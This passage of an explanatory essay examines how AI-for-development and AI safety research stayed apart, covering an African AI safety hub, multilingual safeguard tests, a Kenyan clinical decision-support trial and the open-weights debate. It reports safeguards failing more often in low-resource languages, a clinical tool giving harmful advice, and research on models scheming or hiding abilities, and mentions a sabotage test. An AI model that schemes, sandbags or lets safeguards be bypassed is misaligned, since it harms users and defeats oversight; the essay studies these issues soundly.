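Some of the agenda's writers soon got an institution, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance opened on 28 September 2025. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* calls it the twelfth laboratory in AI4D's African network and the first to specialise in policy and governance. Canada's IDRC and Britain's Foreign Office fund it.

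The hub has three years to do research, train people and influence policy. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines safety fairly technically, as making systems work reliably without causing new harms, and security as defending them against attack. The hub's leaders describe its subject more politically. Jonathan Shock, one of the agenda's co-authors and interim director of the university's AI Initiative, says in Julius (2025), *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, that existential risks are important but that researchers have paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and job losses in Africa.

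Shock also talked about predicting crop diseases and cheap diagnostic tools, which are typical AI for Good topics. He makes a practical argument for linking them to safety. Systems from elsewhere often fail in Africa because the data there are so varied, so a tool that copes with African conditions may be more robust everywhere. If he is right, Neema Mduma's half a million leaf photographs are useful to people who study distributional shift, and safety researchers could help their own work by visiting Arusha. This hypothesis would take fairly few resources to test.

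An official from Britain's science department, which also runs the AI Security Institute, spoke at the opening. This is more contact than the two British programmes had shown at Bletchley, but it isn't joint work. Neither announcement mentions the institute testing anything with the hub.

The university's AI Initiative has also received money from AI safety funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a research fellowship in Cape Town that the initiative ran with AI Safety South Africa and others. The foundation, which supports research on how AI systems cooperate, paid part of the cost, as did the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another safety fund. Manifund's *fund a fellow for the cooperative ai research fellowship*, a fundraising appeal, puts the cost at about $20,500 a fellow, with funding secured for six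 fellows and room for nine more. One of the fellowship's stated aims was to inform the research of the development-funded hub.

The same university initiative has taken money from aid agencies and from the donors who built the AI safety field. The numbers are very small. Six fellows cost about $123,000 in total, less than the average award in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015.

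AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* in 2026 was smaller still. It offered $10,000 in total, across two tracks, for ways to monitor AI's harms in African communities and to test AI systems for use there. But an expert on Kenyan farming could have entered it, despite having nothing to submit to the Future Fund's contest on AGI.

In Cape Town that autumn, IDRC and the Foreign Office also announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, with Google's philanthropic arm and the charity Community Jameel. The alliance will pay for experiments to test which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. IDRC puts the total at over CAD 5 million. According to the UK government, J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, will run the alliance with the consultancy IDinsight.

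This is a welcome attempt to reach the fourth level of evidence, where a trial shows that people are better off. But the same two funders have now set up one body to study whether AI tools help and another to study whether they do harm. A trial of a farming chatbot could test both with the same farmers by measuring their harvests and recording how often the chatbot recommended the wrong pesticide. Whether anyone designs the trials that way depends on the two grantees talking to each other.

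### A conference for "safe and ethical" AI

The most deliberate attempt to bring people together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, attended the association's first conference, held at the OECD in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit. The second ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, also in Paris (Werner, 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries there, and contrasted their mood with the applause at the Delhi summit, which had ended days earlier.

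This is a real change for safety and ethics, because researchers from both fields can now publish in the same proceedings. Roytburg and Miller's own study appeared there in July 2026, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as a sign that bridging has begun. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab describes a panel on human rights and democratic values at the second conference, and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia reports that there were also calls for international "red lines" on AI.

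Roytburg and Miller nevertheless criticise the association's call for papers, which, like most in the field, put safety and ethics in separate tracks. People can then attend the same conference but listen only to their own side, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. Roytburg and Miller propose sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also suggest shared tests in which a model would have to resist attempts to break its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

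Development, by contrast, is not in the association's name, though people who work on it can attend. Marko Grobelnik, one of the experts at the 2026 conference, came from IRCAI, a UNESCO-backed research centre whose remit includes the Sustainable Development Goals. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute, he spoke about real-time monitoring and the strategic risks of generative AI.

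## What the separation cost each community

Few people work on both development and safety, but that does no harm by itself, since most fields have little contact with each other. The separation did harm only where closer contact would probably have changed a test, a tool or a decision. Safety's loss of its place on the summits' agenda between Bletchley and Delhi doesn't qualify, because better relations with aid agencies would hardly have changed the American government's position. A more likely example is Coefficient Giving, which admits that its health work mostly ignores transformative AI, even though the people who could have helped worked for the same funder.

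### Safeguards in languages other than English

Safety research on language models focuses mostly on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main language-processing conferences and workshops. It found a wide and growing gap between English and other languages, even those with plenty of digital text.

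Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) selected 50 papers on low-resource languages from about 1,500 for their review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They found fewer safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for African languages than for languages in other multilingual regions. Seven of the twelve co-authors list an African institution.

In a 2023 experiment, GPT-4's safeguards failed on as many as 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, against fewer than 15% in high-resource ones. Models can also give dangerous answers to users with no bad intentions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, a West African language, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Anyone running a farm-advice or health service would want to know about a mistake like that.

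Governments have tested the problem too. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe a joint exercise by safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), dates the first publication to 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. No development agency appears among the participants. The exercise worked like this:

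1. The teams chose 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Some of the prompts were harmless.
2. They translated the prompts into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set.
3. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two "open-weight" models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters.
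4. A third model graded the answers. People who knew the language then graded them again, and the human verdict counted.

Vij and colleagues counted an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable (they don't reveal which model is which). Every language came within about 10-15% of English. Results were more erratic in Kiswahili, where the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm. When Kiswahili prompts tried to get round the safeguards, only about half of the weaker model's answers were acceptable, and Japanese and Korean did about as badly. English was not always best. On privacy, it scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

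This gap is much smaller than the one from 2023. The models and prompts were different, and including harmless prompts probably narrows the gap because most models handle those well. The exercise also had clear weaknesses, since each result comes from a single run, few people did the grading, and some prompts mentioned Japanese media figures regardless of language. Both models are now old.

The grading model was itself unreliable. Its grades differed from the human graders' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Safety researchers often use one model to judge another, as the British institute did to flag suspicious transcripts in its sabotage test. A model that judges well in English may miss a lot in other languages.

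People who worry mainly about catastrophe have reason to care about AI safety in languages other than English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, warns that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages. The brief is about weapons and serious cyberattacks, where weak safeguards in one language put everyone at risk, including people who don't speak it.

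Closer contact with development workers probably would not have closed the gap. Models learn mostly from English text, and no aid agency could have changed that. Safeguards also lagged in Japanese and Mandarin, even though Japan has its own safety institute. But contact would probably have brought the testing forward by several years, since Masakhane's volunteers were already working on more than 30 African languages by 2020. Lemofouet and colleagues report that safety tools trained on local examples often outperformed those trained on translated English ones. For detecting abusive text in most low-resource languages, though, translating the text into English first worked better.

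### Who does safety research, and who checks it

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe, leaving about eight people in the rest of the world. The sample somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the team recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference in Paris.

They also found that the technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than their colleagues and collaborated less across disciplines. The main obstacles to such studies were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Development economists routinely recruit thousands of farmers, patients and schoolchildren, so more contact with them might have helped with access at least.

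Transformer makes the stronger charge that insularity has weakened the research itself. Many researchers, funders and company staff live and work together in a few parts of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a few ideas can dominate without enough scrutiny. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

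The other example is research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Transformer cites a paper that compares this work with studies of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers hoping to find language saw more of it than was there. According to the paper, most claims about scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already thought AGI could come soon.

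The comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that insularity caused the problem. The ape researchers worked in universities and published in ordinary journals, but still fooled themselves. Safety researchers also criticise one another, as Hendrycks did, and the British institute published a sabotage test that found no sabotage. The better argument is that safety researchers gave up some credibility when they built their own institutions, because peer review and formal training help the public to believe scientists.

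The safety community lacked contact with experimental social science in general, and development research was only one place to find it. An expert on clinic schedules couldn't have judged claims about AI scheming, but a development economist might have asked about the comparison group, because telecentres had embarrassed the field. J-PAL, the anti-poverty research centre, asks applicants for full trials to show how they will randomise and how large a sample they need. A good experimental psychologist would have asked the same questions.

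### How much testing development tools get

Many AI tools in poor countries reach users with little testing. Last Mile Health's *AI in Service of Community Health* (2026) cites a survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, 80% of whom already used AI tools in their daily work. Miller's *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs* lists 44 AI programmes for such workers and found rigorous evaluations of only a handful. Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* notes that tools near the frontier of AI rarely have strong evidence behind them, while the better-studied ones tend to use older methods.

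AI Consult, a tool used in Kenyan clinics, is an exception. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. As an officer types up a visit, GPT-4o compares the notes with Kenyan treatment guidelines and shows a green, yellow or red light with advice.

Two studies came before the main trial. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The tool invented facts in 3.4% of visits and gave actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. It also removed the risk from an officer's own notes in 118 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) then covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer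 treatment errors among officers who had the tool. Doctors counted those errors from the notes, so it is unclear whether patients were better off.

### The trial in Nairobi

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, set out to measure what happened to patients:

1. They randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer can't forget advice between one patient and the next.
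2. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients, who didn't know which group their officer was in.
3. Callers, who didn't know either, phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.
4. Six Kenyan family doctors decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. That meant the patient had returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

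Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. These raw rates don't account for how unevenly the two groups of officers were spread across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the team estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant. The tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

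The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Two independent academics hired by the trial's sponsor calculated that measuring modest effects on deaths and hospital stays might take more than 100,000 patients. The trial team did find better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient and was associated with savings of about 15 cents on antibiotics. Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases are rare, so her story and the trial's result could both be true.

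Agweyu and colleagues looked hard for some kinds of model failure. The doctors on the panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But they considered the officers' decisions to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the officers probably ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

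The team didn't review green lights in the same way. If the tool had wrongly reassured an officer, the team would have found out only if the patient's treatment failed or the visit was among the 2,000 whose notes the doctors graded. The published trial doesn't include deliberate attempts to make the model fail or a comparison of its performance in different languages. The paper acknowledges that the results apply to one version of one model, but the team didn't test what happens when the version changes. Kenya's medical-device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so it didn't ask for such tests either.

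Closer contact with safety researchers could have added simple checks, such as running stored notes through each new version of the model or planting errors in them to see whether the light turns red, though it wouldn't have changed the main result. Safety researchers would have gained at least as much. Those who study scalable oversight, one of Amodei's five problems, often have to simulate the human supervisors. Penda had more than fifty officers supervising a real model every day under time pressure, and it had a record of when they overruled the model. Neither community seems to have used the clinics to study that problem, which makes this the clearest loss for both.

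### The evidence alliance

The AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, run by J-PAL and IDinsight, started in 2025 with £2.75 million, including £1 million from Britain's Foreign Office, according to the UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. The alliance is part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google's philanthropic arm. J-PAL (2025) plans to study harms as well as benefits.

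J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) points out that AI systems produce plenty of data on their own accuracy and use, but these data can't show whether the tools help people learn more or improve their health. Completed trials were "still scarce" in February 2026.

J-PAL's wider fund for such work, *Project AI Evidence* (2025), offers up to $200,000 for a full trial and $75,000 for a pilot. At the full-trial rate, the whole $7.5 million would pay for 37 trials. That is a lot for a field with so few, but the same money would be nowhere near enough for a single trial with 100,000 patients. The fund's sample questions include whether apps that identify crop diseases from photographs help small-scale farmers, which KilimoAI's published figures do not answer. The first round also paid for studies of classroom tools. One tool, according to MIT News, helps Kenyan teachers find gaps in pupils' learning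 and adapt their lesson plans.

The sample questions on health cover how staff respond when AI challenges their judgement and how to reduce discrimination in the tools. They don't cover whether safeguards work in Swahili or what happens after a model update. Researchers could still study these topics, because the pilot grants can fund model evaluations. A related fund for AI in primary care also has a track on safety and usability in early use, according to *Poverty Action Lab Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH)* from Scotland's International Development Alliance.

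The separation didn't cause the shortage of trials. Trials are slow and expensive, and safety researchers don't run many either. But development funders are now working out, largely on their own, how to test models for failures, which safety institutes have been doing since 2023.

### The case for staying apart

One defence of the separation is specialisation, since designing a trial in 16 clinics and telling whether a model is hiding its abilities each usually take years to learn. The joint language test suggests that specialists can cooperate without merging. Singapore's institute ran the models, each of the other institutes graded answers in one to three languages, and all of them then returned to their own work.

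Another defence of the separation is that safety researchers needed protection from scepticism. In 2009 the AI profession's own panel advised scientists to reassure the public about radical outcomes. Krueger, the Montreal professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Aid agencies, which must show results for people who are poor now, would have been even less likely to pay for work on machines that didn't exist. A few rich donors who didn't need anyone's approval kept the research going until governments took it up.

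This is a good defence of the years before about 2015, but it has weakened since. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. The field no longer needs protection from the profession, and the habits it formed while protected also keep out people with useful objections.

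The separation may also have protected AI for good. An aid agency could fund Swahili language data without having to explain to taxpayers its views on whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Open-weight models

Defenders of the separation can also say that the two communities want conflicting things, so each needs its own advocates. The clearest example is their disagreement over whether companies should release the weights, or trained parameters, of powerful models.

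The development argument for releasing models is mostly about control. Penda's tool depends on a model that OpenAI hosts. If the company raises the price or withdraws that version, the clinics lose the system they spent two years testing. A clinic that downloads a model can keep the same version indefinitely, run it where the internet is unreliable, and keep patients' records in the country. Local researchers can also improve it. Several of the methods that Lemofouet and colleagues review for strengthening safeguards in low-resource languages adjust a model's internal parameters, sometimes without further training, and outsiders can use them only if they have those parameters. On this view, openness improves safety in the places that safety research has neglected.

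The argument for restriction starts from the fact that a release cannot be undone. A company can correct a hosted model, watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users, but it can do none of this once people have their own copies. Users can also train the safeguards away, perhaps by accident. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the training material is harmless, so a well-meaning team adapting a model to Hausa could make it less safe. For most models the damage would be limited. But if a model could really help someone make a biological weapon, one of the dangers ministers named in Seoul, the harm would spread far beyond the country that wanted the model, and places with few doctors would probably suffer most.

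Much of the disagreement is about quantities. Suppose that releasing a model's weights, rather than offering cheap hosted access, would save *B* extra lives, but would add a probability *p* of a disaster that kills *L* people. Counting only lives, release is worthwhile if

$$B > pL$$

In an invented example, releasing a model saves 20,000 lives but adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would kill 10 million people. The expected lives saved and lost are equal when *p* is 0.2%. Someone who puts *p* at 0.02% expects 2,000 deaths and would release the model. Someone who puts it at 2% expects 200,000 deaths and would not. These two people could agree completely about the value of a Kenyan patient's life and still want opposite policies.

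*B* is also easy to overstate, because it counts only the benefit that open weights add to hosted access. The Nairobi trial used a hosted model, and even there the benefit to patients was too small to detect. People who test for dangerous abilities estimate *p* and people who run trials estimate *B*, so neither community can work out the answer alone. The conflict is a reason for each to have its own advocates, but a poor reason for them not to talk.

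For most development tools the conflict doesn't arise. A program that recognises maize diseases wouldn't help a terrorist, and few safety researchers would object to releasing it. For stronger models there are compromises, such as releasing weights only after tests find no dangerous abilities, or after a delay that gives others time to prepare. People in poorer countries can fairly reply that a delay leaves them with older tools and that foreign companies would still make the decision. In his foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's IT minister supported both responsible openness and dangerous-capability thresholds, which are compatible until a model that poor countries want crosses one of the thresholds.
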